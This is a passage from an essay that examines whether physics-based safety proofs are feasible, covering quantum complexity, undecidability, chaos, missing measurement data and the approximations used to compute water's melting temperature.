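The spin of an electron has two levels, up and down. Its quantum state consists of two complex numbers, called *amplitudes*, whose squared magnitudes give the probabilities of finding the spin up or down. Two spins have four joint configurations, each with its own amplitude: *a* for up-up, *b* for up-down, *c* for down-up and *d* for down-down. If *ad* = *bc*, each spin has its own state, and the four amplitudes can be calculated from those two states. Otherwise the spins are *entangled*, and describing each one separately does not give the joint state. Each additional two-level particle doubles the number of configurations, so *n* of them need 2ⁿ amplitudes.

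For *n* = 50, that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, which take up 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each. For *n* = 300, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A speck of iron a thousandth of a millimetre across has tens of billions of atoms.

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind a large part of physics and all of chemistry were completely known, but that applying them exactly leads to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". He therefore called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atomic systems without too much computation.

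The number 2ⁿ alone doesn't prove him right, because a full description of *n* tossed coins also takes 2ⁿ probabilities, but the expected number of heads is easy to calculate. The relevant measure is how much work it takes to answer a particular question, and the strongest results on that come from complexity theory.

### Ground states and the exact density functional

The *ground state* of a system is its state of lowest energy. Chemists want to know this energy partly because a molecule takes the shape that minimises it. Complexity theorists ask how fast the work of computing it grows with the size of the system. The class NP contains problems whose solutions an ordinary computer can check quickly, even if finding them is hard. In the corresponding quantum class, QMA, the proposed solution is a quantum state and a quantum computer checks it. The hardest problems in QMA are called QMA-complete,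 and theorists believe even quantum computers cannot solve them efficiently.

Alexei Kitaev proved that estimating the ground-state energy is QMA-complete for general systems with local interactions, but this left open whether the hard cases resemble real matter. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, came closer to real matter with the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the sites of a grid and repel each other when two share a site. They started from a spin problem already known to be QMA-complete and rebuilt its interactions from simpler ones by inserting extra spins that pass an influence from one neighbour to the next. Through a chain of translations, they turned this problem into the Hubbard model with a magnetic field that differs from site to site. A fast method for finding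 that model's ground-state energy would therefore solve every problem in QMA.

They used this to find a limit on density functional theory, the most widely used way of calculating how electrons behave in molecules and solids. The theory replaces the enormous joint state of the electrons with their density ρ, which says how many electrons to expect at each point in space. The ground-state energy is then

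*E*₀ = min over ρ of { energy of ρ in the external field + *F*[ρ] }

The functional *F* is the same for every system of electrons and contains all the difficulty of their interaction. If *F* could be computed efficiently, an ordinary computer could carry out the minimisation for the Hubbard model, and every problem in QMA could be solved efficiently, which almost nobody expects. Practitioners approximate *F* instead. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) counts hundreds of proposed approximations and calls the result a "semi" first-principles method.

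Computational chemists usually choose a fixed set of orbitals, the building blocks for the electrons' state, and look for the lowest energy within that set. O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues (2021) proved in *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* that this problem is also QMA-complete, even without a magnetic field. But their proof encodes the hard problem in the orbitals themselves, which they describe as artificial, since no nuclei hold the electrons where the orbitals put them. It is not known whether the problem stays hard for well-chosen orbitals, or when the only outside force comes from nuclei at fixed positions, as in a real molecule.

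All of these are worst-case results. They show that no fast method handles every instance, but they don't establish how hard it is to calculate the properties of one particular steel. Schuch and Verstraete also point out that their proof concerns very high accuracy, and that density functional theory succeeds in practice because much lower accuracy is usually enough.

Results about ground states should also be read cautiously because some materials may not settle into theirs. If a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any piece of matter, as most physicists believe, then matter cannot quickly settle into a ground state that quantum computers cannot find quickly. A material with such a ground state would get stuck in some other state, as glass does when it cools without crystallising, and its properties would depend on how it was made. An engineer would then need to know the sample's history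 more than its ground state.

### Questions that no algorithm answers

There are questions about matter that no algorithm can answer, however long it runs. The best-known one concerns the *spectral gap*, the energy difference between the ground state and the next state above it. A gap often makes a phase of matter stable, because disturbing the material takes a minimum amount of energy. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that no algorithm can decide, for every possible set of interactions, whether the material has a gap.

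Their proof builds a *Turing machine*, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, into the material. Cubitt and colleagues designed a square grid of particles whose ground state contains the whole history of the machine's run, with an energy penalty for halting. A single penalty would shrink to zero as the grid grows, so they laid out the grid in a tile pattern that makes room for more and more copies of the run. With the penalties combined, the grid has a gap if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always detect the gap could therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

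For some grids, therefore, the axioms of mathematics don't settle whether there is a gap. The theorem of Cubitt and colleagues is about infinitely large grids, so it doesn't contradict Tegmark and Omohundro's appeal to Gödel, which concerned computers with finitely many states. A long enough calculation always gives the energies of a finite block of material.

A small disturbance can also remove the undecidability from these materials. Other researchers had extended the result to a single chain of particles, which divides itself into segments, each with its own run of the machine. Each segment lowers the chain's energy by a minute amount. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) added a fixed energy penalty ε for each boundary between segments. However small ε is, it outweighs the energy reduction from segments beyond a certain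 length. Only shorter segments then matter, and a program can check those one by one, so the question becomes decidable. They proved this for one family of chains and one kind of disturbance, but no real material matches its description exactly, so the result is a good reason to doubt that undecidability of this type ever causes problems for engineers.

A difficulty with lower limits on the gap may matter more, because a safety proof would need the gap to be at least a certain size to show that a material resists disturbance. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap in the interior of an infinite system, where the edges have no influence. It gives an algorithm whose proved upper limits come as close to the true value as one likes, although nobody can say in advance how long that will take. It also proves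 that no general algorithm can produce lower limits that come as close. Mathematicians have proved lower limits for particular models, but each model needed its own argument.

Xu and colleagues give an example of how unreliable the alternative can be. Large simulations of a magnet whose atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons, first gave strong evidence of a gap. Later simulations found signs that there is none, and the question is still open. With their own algorithm, Xu and colleagues have so far certified only that the gap is no larger than 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbouring atoms.

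### What better methods and quantum computers change

Most matter is far more orderly than the worst case. In a chain of particles with an energy gap, distant parts are only weakly entangled, and physicists can compress the ground state into one small set of matrices per particle. With matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, a chain of 300 particles takes about 600 million numbers instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia note that efficient algorithms exist for all gapped chains. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) report similar success for ordinary molecules. For chains of carbon and hydrogen, the computation needed for a good approximate method grows only in proportion to the length of the chain, and the error per carbon atom stays constant.

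Classical computers have recently handled a hard case too, the FeMo-cofactor. This is a cluster of seven iron atoms, a molybdenum atom, nine sulfur atoms and a carbon atom, where the enzyme nitrogenase turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Many researchers thought ordinary computers could not simulate its electrons, and it became a standard target for quantum computers. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, calculated the ground-state energy of the usual model on classical machines. They realised that the difficulty lay mainly in ranking many candidate states, each of them fairly simple. The spins can be arranged in 35 ways, and the choice of where to put the extra electrons brings the total to 78,750 configurations. They ranked the candidates with hundreds of quick calculations, applied two more computationally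 demanding methods to the best ones, and extrapolated to an energy that they believe is accurate to about 1 kilocalorie per mole.

Little of this impressive result would pass a proof checker. The largest calculation gives a strict upper limit 8.76 kilocalories per mole above the estimate, which relies on extrapolation to reach the lower value. If a reaction's energy barrier were uncertain by that much, its predicted speed at room temperature would be uncertain by a factor of more than two million. Errors often cancel when chemists subtract one energy from another, but a safety proof would have to establish that they do. The model also leaves out most of the surrounding protein and holds the atoms still.

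Quantum computers help most with running the laws forward. The state of *n* qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, and the number of operations needed to simulate *n* particles with local interactions grows moderately with *n* and with the time simulated. Quantum computers help less with finding ground states, because the usual algorithm succeeds with a probability equal to the squared overlap between the starting state and the true ground state. Lee and colleagues found that the best simple starting state for the FeMo-cofactor has a squared overlap of about 10⁻⁷, so the algorithm would need about ten million runs. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives an estimate of 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours for a smaller model of the same cluster. As is usual in the field, that estimate leaves out preparing the starting state. Ten million such runs would take about 27,000 years.

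A better starting state avoids this. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) examines how the choice of orbitals affects both the overlap and the work of preparing the state. But finding a better state takes a good classical calculation, and Lee and colleagues suspect that a calculation good enough to find it could often have found the energy by itself. They saw no evidence yet that quantum computers will be exponentially faster across chemistry.

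Quantum hardware has meanwhile started to produce results on materials. In March, IBM (2026) announced that one of its quantum processors had reproduced neutron-scattering measurements on a magnetic crystal. In July, IBM (2026) and the software company Algorithmiq announced a simulation that no classical method could reliably match. These are the companies' own claims, and in the July work the classical methods contradicted each other, so there was no known correct answer to compare with. The team deliberately varied the noise in the machine, ran the calculation on several processors, and trusted the results because they stayed stable. This is a sensible test of the hardware, but it doesn't put a limit on the error, which a safety proof would need.

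Even a perfect quantum computer would need roughly one qubit for every two-level particle it simulates, so a machine that could simulate every atom in the tank would have to be about as big as the tank.

### Growing errors

Suppose that computing power were free. The engineer would still enter the starting state with some error, and in many systems errors grow exponentially. Let two copies of a system start a distance δ₀ apart. In a *chaotic* system, the distance δ grows at a rate proportional to itself as long as it is small:

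dδ/d*t* = λδ, so δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(λ*t*)

A forecast stops being useful when δ reaches the largest error Δ that the engineer can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If an error grows exponentially at a rate λ of 1 per second from 10⁻¹⁰ metres (about the width of an atom), it reaches a tolerance of 10 centimetres after *T* = ln(10⁹), or about 21 seconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000), or about 7 seconds. A one-minute forecast would need a starting error below 10⁻²⁷ metres, about a trillionth of the radius of a proton.

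Quantum mechanics rules out such precision anyway. Under the uncertainty principle, the product of the uncertainties in an object's position and velocity is at least ħ/2*m*, where *m* is its mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a one-gram object with the same growth rate, the best trade-off between these uncertainties leaves an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which gives a horizon of 34 seconds.

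How much a small error affects a prediction depends on λ, the exponential rate at which the error grows. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but errors in their predicted positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of e. A 15-metre error in the Earth's position would take more than 100 million years to grow to the size of its orbit. Errors grow much faster for molecules in air. A molecule travels a few hundred times its own radius between collisions, and each collision multiplies an error in its position by roughly that factor. An error of a ten-billionth of a molecule's width grows to the full width in about four collisions, which takes less than a nanosecond.

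Turbulent fluids can be worse than the formula suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that their forecast horizon may have a ceiling that no measurement can raise. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so errors in them spread sooner. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy of half the size takes about 0.63 times as long to turn over. If an error needs one turnover to spread from each size to the next, and the largest eddies take a time τ, the times add up to

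τ + 0.63τ + 0.40τ + … ≈ 2.7τ

Measuring ever smaller eddies adds ever shorter terms to this sum. For the weather, estimates of the ceiling are usually around two weeks.

Chaotic behavior is still bounded. The exponential formula holds only while the error is small, and two molecules in a closed box never get further apart than the box allows. The engineer can still track the volume of water in the tank, even though she loses track of every molecule within a tiny fraction of a second. With about 10²⁷ molecules, the individual deviations almost entirely cancel, and quantities such as pressure stay as steady as if there were no chaos. Chaos defeats a safety argument only when the specification depends on details that chaos makes unpredictable, such as where a tumbling piece of debris lands or which way a crack turns.

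### Motion that no one can foretell even from exact data

In some systems, even knowing the exact starting state wouldn't help. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle moving through a suitable landscape of forces in three dimensions can simulate a Turing machine. The successive digits of the particle's coordinates encode the symbols on the machine's tape. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region depends on whether the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide that in every case. In 2021, Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of an ideal, frictionless fluid in which the path of a drifting particle has the same property. Their fluid fills a curved three-dimensional space designed for the purpose.

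"Does it ever enter this region?" is the form of a safety question, so no program can correctly report, for every physical system, whether it is safe. The same theorem applies to software verifiers, and engineers get around it by writing programs they know how to verify. The theorem's physical relevance is also limited because Moore's particle needs infinitely many exact digits. Heat and vibration would blur all but the first few, erasing most of the tape, much as the small added ε did in the chain of Castilla-Castellano and Lucia.

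### The unknown starting state

The remaining obstacle is supplying the data. The full tank holds about 3 × 10²⁷ water molecules. If we ignore quantum mechanics and record only each molecule's position and velocity, as six eight-byte numbers, we need 1.6 × 10²⁹ bytes. At one bit per atom, the memory would need about 130 times as many atoms as the water contains. Quantum mechanics also makes the measurement impossible in principle, because no experiment can fully determine the unknown state of a single object. Physicists reconstruct quantum states by measuring many identical copies, which a single tank does not provide.

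Dickson applies this objection to biology, where proponents of safety proofs see some of their most important uses. He considers a proof that a given DNA sequence is harmless. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require physically simulating the virus and the whole body, roughly 36 trillion cells, over several years. To show how far away that is, he cites a 2022 simulation by a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms.

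The gap is larger than this description suggests. Two billion is the number of atoms in the cell, a bacterium that biologists had stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. The Illinois group modeled how molecules spread and react, with reaction rates taken largely from experiments, and did not calculate the motion of individual atoms. An atom-by-atom simulation advances in steps of about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating 20 minutes would take 6 × 10¹⁷ steps. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps cannot be run in parallel. A computer that finished a step every microsecond would need 19,000 years. The forces in such simulations normally contain fitted parameters too.

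Progress since then has come from the coarser kind of model. In 2025 the same group reported simulations of the bacterium's complete cycle of about 100 minutes, including growth, DNA copying and division. Because the simulated reactions happen at random, every run produced a different cell. Other groups now train neural networks on measurements of gene activity to predict how a cell responds to a drug or a genetic change, and the Arc Institute released one such model in 2025. On the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, such a model is a black-box simulator at Level 1, well below the Level 4 models that rest on physical law.

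Dickson's example for the starting data is the brain. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct the computer's tracing of the cells by hand. At the same resolution, a whole brain would need about 1.4 zettabytes, or 1.4 billion terabytes. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with around 200,000 cells and half a billion connections between them. By then, the only complete maps of adult brains that had been published were of much smaller animals, such as the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons.

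Such maps also record less than a simulation needs. Researchers make them from thin slices of dead tissue, which preserve the wiring but not the voltages and chemical concentrations of the living brain. The MICrONS team partly addressed this by recording the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, but these recordings are a sample of the brain's behaviour rather than its full physical state.

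Dickson concludes that neither the models nor the data for strong guarantees will exist in the near term for most of the threats people worry about. He extends the point to misinformation, where a proof about a chatbot's answer would have to cover everyone who might read it and whatever they might do with it. This point is sound, because a developer cannot use physics to predict who will forward a message.

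Dickson's DNA example is a less convincing objection to what the proponents plan. A reader commented under his essay that he had attacked a much larger task than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That proof has to show that the machine refuses particular sequences, which doesn't require simulating a patient. This reply works if the specification only covers pathogens that somebody has listed. To cover new viruses as well, someone must still judge which sequences are dangerous, and that judgement rests on biological evidence of the kind that Dickson says is missing.

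Engineers can also reduce the data they need by preparing a system in a known state instead of measuring its state, but nobody can do this with a human body, a city or the atmosphere. A processor starts with a reset that puts every memory cell into a known condition, whatever it held before. The designer of the tank can inspect the valve, start with the tank empty, and write a proof that covers every arrangement of molecules consistent with those conditions.

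### Which kind of grounding survives

Because of these obstacles, we cannot derive the outcome from the laws for any device an engineer would want to protect. Better computers would not help, because errors would still grow and data would still be missing. Premise 3 of the argument for physics-based proofs can therefore be kept only in its weaker form, as a claim about limits on the outcome.

The inability to simulate a system in detail hardly affects proofs that rule out an outcome. For the tank that fills from a sealed reservoir, the engineer needs one measurement of the reservoir instead of 10²⁷ particle positions, however chaotic the flow. Omohundro's reply to critics, that a proof can use invariants and enclosures instead of simulation, also relies on not needing the detailed state.

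Layering also remains possible, since a model that works in litres doesn't have to track molecules. But part of the computing problem remains. When nobody can calculate the strength of a steel or the speed of a reaction with a proven error bound, the engineer has to measure it, and her proof then depends on how well the measured sample represents the material in the machine.

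## Approximations on the way from atoms to materials

Physicists calculate a material's properties from basic laws by simplifying in stages rather than following every particle. They go from quarks to nuclei, from nuclei and electrons to the forces between molecules, and from those forces to a liquid or a solid. Each stage is an *abstraction step*, which leaves something out, so a safety proof built in layers needs a proved limit on the error each step introduces.

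The freezing point of water is a convenient test because the correct answer is well known, 273.15 kelvin (K) at ordinary pressure. Byrnes and Habryka argued over this example in the discussion under Dickson's essay. Byrnes expects that unlimited computing power would give the right answer from the Standard Model alone, whereas Habryka says nobody has come close to explaining how water freezes from first principles without relying on observations of real water.

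Simulations determine the melting temperature, at which a molecule has the same *free energy* (energy minus temperature times entropy) in ice as in liquid water. Melting takes about 62 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per molecule. If a calculation makes ice too stable by a small amount δ, the melting temperature comes out too high by about

Δ*T* = (273 K / 62 meV) × δ

or 4.4 K for every meV. Pulling a water molecule apart into separate electrons and nuclei would take about 2,080 eV. An error of one part in two million in that energy therefore shifts the melting temperature by 4.4 K, unless the same error occurs in both phases and cancels.

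### From quarks to nuclei

Much of the Core Theory, including the weak force, neutrinos and muons, has no bearing on ice. Nobody has included gravity between molecules in a simulation of ice, but Byrnes says this is no reason for doubt. The energy of the gravitational attraction between two neighbouring water molecules is about 10⁻³³ eV, while that of the hydrogen bond between them is roughly 0.2 eV.

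The strong force binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and binds these into nuclei. In 2008, the Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal collaboration calculated the proton's mass by the lattice method. The calculation used three other particle masses as inputs, and its result matched experiment within an uncertainty of about 3.5 per cent. An oxygen nucleus has 16 protons and neutrons, far too many for this method. In 2024, Byrnes put the practical limit at around two. Nuclear physicists therefore treat protons and neutrons as the basic objects and fit the forces between them to experiments.

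Simulations of water treat each nucleus as a point with a measured mass and charge, ignoring its size. Including the size would shift the energy by less than 1 meV per oxygen atom, according to a standard formula. Almost all of this shift comes from the innermost electrons, which are nearly the same in ice and in liquid water, so it cancels when the two are compared. The estimate is sound, though it uses a measured nuclear radius rather than one derived from the fundamental laws.

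### From electrons and nuclei to forces

A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and an oxygen nucleus about 29,000 times, so the electrons adjust almost at once when the nuclei move. Physicists calculate the electrons' lowest energy for each fixed arrangement of the nuclei, then use these energies to calculate how the nuclei move. This *Born–Oppenheimer approximation* ignores the slight delay in the electrons' response. Physicists check it by calculating the next correction and confirming that it is small.

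Finding the electrons' energy for hundreds of molecules takes a much rougher approximation. Most groups use density functional theory with one of its many approximate functionals. One of these, SCAN, satisfies known mathematical properties of the exact functional by design. Another, revPBE-D3, includes a separate formula for the weak attraction between molecules, with constants fitted to other substances. Two variants, SCAN0 (10 per cent) and revPBE0-D3 (25 per cent), replace part of the exchange term in the energy with an exact expression that takes longer to compute.

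Researchers can refine the numerical settings of such a calculation until the result stops changing, but SCAN remains an approximation to the exact functional whatever the settings. They can therefore detect its error only by comparing its results with experiment, with better methods on small systems, or with other functionals. Reinhardt and Cheng (2021), in *Quantum-mechanical exploration of the phase diagram of water*, used three functionals and found that the results differed from each other about as much as they differed from experiment. Such a spread gives a rough estimate of the error but not an upper limit, since all the functionals may be wrong in the same direction.

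The choice of functional is the first unverified judgement. Ibrahim, Lysogorskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Water Phase Diagram from a General-Purpose Atomic Cluster Expansion Potential*, justify their choice partly by noting that the functional's attraction term offsets other errors and describes liquid water in line with experiment. They did not fit anything to the melting temperature, so the calculation is first-principles in the usual sense, but observations of water still influenced their choice of functional.

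*Coupled-cluster theory* can be improved systematically, unlike density functionals. It describes how electrons avoid each other in pairs, then in groups of three, four and so on, and approaches the exact answer as larger groups are included. The usual version stops at an estimate for groups of three. Its computing time grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the system multiplies that time by 128.

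O'Neill, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy*, made coupled cluster calculations practical for liquid water by applying them to small clusters of molecules cut from a simulation. A machine-learned model then corrected a density functional by the difference between the two methods. They enlarged the clusters until the results settled, which took about 23 molecules. They also used larger and larger sets of mathematical functions to describe the electrons. One enlargement lowered the density of water by 10 per cent, and an extrapolation to even larger sets changed it little. The final density is within 1 per cent of the measured value, and the simulated water is densest at 280 K, compared with 277 K for real water. These convergence checks are careful, but they assume that a result that has stopped changing will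 not change again.

The water model MB-pol also builds on coupled-cluster theory. Its developers fitted it to the calculated energies of pairs and triples of water molecules. According to *Aqueous Solution Chemistry In Silico and the Role of Data Driven Approaches* (2024), they did not fit it directly to the structure or thermodynamics of bulk water, so its results for bulk water are real predictions.

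### From forces to simulated ice and water

Even a relatively fast functional is too slow for the millions of steps that a melting simulation needs. Researchers therefore calculate the forces for a few thousand arrangements of molecules and train a machine-learning model on those results to predict the rest. Models trained on the same functional should give the same melting temperature, but *Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 246, 275, 290.5 and 296 K for four models trained on revPBE0-D3.

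In *Training Dataset Matters for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), the same group traced much of this to the choice of training data. One model had learned ordinary liquid water from 409 arrangements, all at a density of 0.999 grams per cubic centimetre, almost exactly that of real water. The model gave a density of 1.001, but Li and colleagues got only 0.925 when they simulated water directly with the functional, without a learned model. The training data had built the measured density into the model, which made the functional seem more accurate than it is.

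Another model, from 2019, was trained on no ice and hardly any liquid near room temperature. It predicted a melting temperature of 267 K, 6 K too low. Li and colleagues trained a new network on both ice and liquid and got 303 K. When they retrained the older type of network on fuller data, its energy difference between ice and water agreed with that of their new network. The more faithful model's prediction was therefore further from the measured melting temperature, and choosing the model that best matched experiment would have meant keeping the less faithful one.

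Their own check is limited too. They trained four networks on the same data, adding more until the forces the networks predicted agreed closely in more than 99.9 per cent of the arrangements explored, but the networks could share an error. The liquid simulated with the new network is still 3.5 per cent less dense than in the direct simulation, and nobody has checked the 303 K figure directly, because that would take far too much computing time.

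A better check is to correct the learned model's results back to the functional. Hilpert and Kresse (2026), in *Accurate Thermophysical Properties of Water using Machine-Learned Potentials*, took 5,000 arrangements from a simulation, calculated the energy of each with the functional, and gave each the weight

*w* = exp[−(*E*_functional − *E*_model)/*kT*]

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The weighted average of a quantity is then, in principle, the value the functional itself would give. This works only if the two energies are close. For an older type of model, 520 arrangements had weights above 6 and one reached 705, so a few outliers would have determined the average. For their more accurate network the method worked. It tests the model against the functional without using any observation of water, but its error bars are statistical, and they applied it to the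 density rather than to the melting temperature.

### The calculated melting temperatures

To find the melting temperature, researchers either simulate ice and water side by side and see which one grows, or calculate the free energy of each and find the temperature at which the two are equal. The statistical error is usually about 1 K.

Hydrogen nuclei are so light that their quantum behaviour matters. Simulations represent it by replacing each nucleus with a ring of up to 64 linked copies. In MB-pol, a model of water, quantum effects raise the free energy by 385.20 meV per molecule in ice and 384.44 meV in the liquid. Only the 0.76 meV difference affects the melting temperature, lowering it by about 4 K.

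The distances from 273 K in the table are for the calculation with quantum nuclei where one exists. Li and colleagues quote the MB-pol values from Bore and Paesani (2023), *Realistic phase diagram of water from “first principles” data-driven quantum simulations*, and three of the revPBE0-D3 values from other groups.

| Method for the electrons | Learned model | Classical nuclei (K) | Quantum nuclei (K) | Distance from 273 K | Source |
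|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | neural network | 311 | 330 | +57 | Li and colleagues |
| SCAN0 | neural network | 308 | 322 | +49 | Li and colleagues |
| revPBE-D3 | neural network | 298 | 313 | +40 | Li and colleagues |
| revPBE-D3 | atomic cluster expansion | 305 | – | +32 | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| revPBE0-D3 | neural network, 2025 | 296 | 303 | +30 | Li and colleagues |
| revPBE0-D3 | neural network, 2024 | 290.5 | – | +17 | Li and colleagues |
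| revPBE0-D3 | neural network, 2019 | 275 | 267 | −6 | Li and colleagues |
| revPBE0-D3 | kernel method | 246 | – | −27 | Li and colleagues |
| RPBE-D3 | graph neural network | 284 | – | +11 | Hilpert and Kresse |
| MB-pol | neural network | 266 | 262 | −11 | Li and colleagues |

For the SCAN functional, the learned models agree on the melting point of ice to within 2 K. With classical nuclei, Li and colleagues obtained 311 K, an earlier model gave 310 K, and *Phase equilibrium of water with hexagonal and cubic ice* (2021) implies 312 K. The remaining error of nearly 40 K must therefore come mostly from the functional.

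Including quantum effects makes the melting temperatures of all four functionals less accurate, although it should improve them. Ice made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen with weaker quantum effects, melts at 277 K, higher than ordinary ice, which shows that quantum effects lower ordinary ice's melting temperature. With the four functionals, quantum effects instead raise it by 7 to 19 K. MB-pol gets the direction right, and so does a calculation for cubic ice in *Performing Path Integral Molecular Dynamics Using Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Molecular Simulation Framework* (2025), where quantum effects lower the melting temperature from 295 K to about 285 K.

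Some published comparisons with experiment do not show such errors. In *Understanding the Density Maximum of Water with Machine Learned Potentials*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) closely reproduce how the density of water changes with temperature, after shifting the curves so that the melting temperatures coincide. Their simulated ice melts at 314 K. They disclose the shift, which is a reasonable way to study the shape of the curve, but an engineer who wants to know what happens at 280 K needs the unshifted curve.

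General-purpose models, which cover most chemical elements, are convenient but not yet more reliable. *ILMlip* (2026) reports melting temperatures for seven other materials with an average error of 58 K. In *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025), the average errors of such models for the energies of different ices range from 11 to 546 meV.

How much such errors matter for safety depends on the specification. The 100-litre tank, for instance, cannot hold 95 litres of water once it freezes, because freezing expands water by 9 per cent. The densities that Li and colleagues calculated at melting imply an expansion of 7 per cent with SCAN, 11 per cent with MB-pol and only 1 per cent with revPBE0-D3. An engineer using revPBE0-D3 would calculate 96 litres of ice and wrongly conclude that the tank is safe. A verifier would accept every line of her proof, because the mistake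 is in the choice of functional.

Even an exact calculation of water's melting temperature would not be enough to predict when the water in a tank will freeze. Very pure droplets can stay liquid down to about 235 K, but dust or a scratch on the tank wall can start freezing at a much higher temperature. Dissolved salt lowers the melting temperature itself.

### What Byrnes and Habryka disagree about

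Byrnes says that physicists know what they are leaving out at each step and why, and can check the loss of accuracy with a somewhat more exact calculation if they need to. For water, that description fits the approximations involving gravity, the size of the nuclei, the motion of the electrons, and the cluster sizes in coupled-cluster theory, but not the density functionals. Ibrahim and colleagues note that adding exact exchange should improve the calculated phase diagram but does not seem to do so systematically.

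Byrnes's claim about unlimited computing power concerns the laws themselves and can't be tested directly. The best indirect evidence is MB-pol, which predicts water's freezing point to within 11 K without having been fitted to bulk water. At 4.4 K per meV, that is an error of about 2.5 meV per molecule. Any contribution from unknown physics large enough to affect freezing would have to fit within errors of this size. At the time of the discussion, Byrnes was not sure whether anyone had calculated the freezing point this way, so these results strengthen his case.

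Byrnes also raises the objection to his own view that even when a paper's code has no adjustable parameters, its authors may have tried different approximations until they got the right answer. He thinks this happens in individual papers but not in the field as a whole, based partly on his own experience in molecular simulation and partly on the history of semiconductor *band gaps*, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current.

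For decades, density functional theory was almost the only computationally feasible way to calculate band gaps from first principles, and it consistently underestimated them. Silicon has a measured gap of 1.17 eV at low temperature, but common functionals give about half of that. For germanium, the measured gap is 0.74 eV and the same functionals give roughly zero, which would make it a metal. Byrnes argues that this well-known error would have disappeared if researchers had been adjusting their methods to match experiment.

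Part of the reason for the error is known. The usual calculation takes the gap from a set of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones. The true gap is

*E*_gap = *E*_imaginary + Δ

where Δ is a jump in the potential when an electron joins the material. Common functionals leave Δ out, and even the exact functional would give too small a gap without it. More expensive methods calculate the energy of adding or removing an electron and usually come much closer.

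This is good evidence of honesty, as are the melting temperatures in the table, since researchers openly published values that are 30 to 57 K too high. But it does not show how much the methods depend on observation. When researchers need a usable band gap, they often shift the calculated one to the measured value, and the developers of one popular method fitted its constants to measured gaps. The shift matters because the number of free electrons in a pure semiconductor is proportional to exp(−*E*_gap/2*kT*). At room temperature, a gap that is 0.5 eV too small makes the calculated number of free electrons about 16,000 times too large.

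Habryka objects that physicists have no general method for getting from one level of description to the next. They make different simplifications for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, which they choose based on observation. Often they do not know how the levels connect and use measurements made at the higher level instead. He thinks the resulting models are usually more accurate than any derived from the lower level.

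The evidence on accuracy is mixed. TIP4P/Ice, a simple model fitted to the melting of ice, puts the melting point at about 270 K, which is more accurate than most entries in the table. But Li and colleagues also list a fitted model that gets the densities right and puts the melting point at 251 K. Fitted models tend to be reliable for the properties they were fitted to, but a safety proof may depend on other properties.

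Habryka also says that a highly educated person who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure, for instance into the dense form ice VII. Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce the regions of temperature and pressure where ices Ih (ordinary ice), II, V, VI and VII are stable, though they wrongly find that ice III is never the most stable form. Their result doesn't refute Habryka, because they started each simulation from a crystal structure that experimenters had already found.

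Calculations can predict how a material behaves before anyone observes it. Reinhardt and Cheng compared 50 ice structures, including some that nobody has observed. In 1999, first-principles simulations predicted that at extreme pressures the hydrogen in ice flows through a fixed lattice of oxygen, and experimenters confirmed this "superionic" ice about two decades later. However, the people who did these calculations had learned from decades of experiments which approximations to trust.

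He accepts that physicists can rule out particular influences, such as gravity between molecules. He doubts that they can rule out every influence they have not thought of, especially one that appears only when many particles come together. Precision tests of the Core Theory make new forces of this kind unlikely, but known forces can also have unexpected effects in large collections of particles. A simplified model can leave out these effects without anyone noticing.

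### Why knowing the laws is not enough

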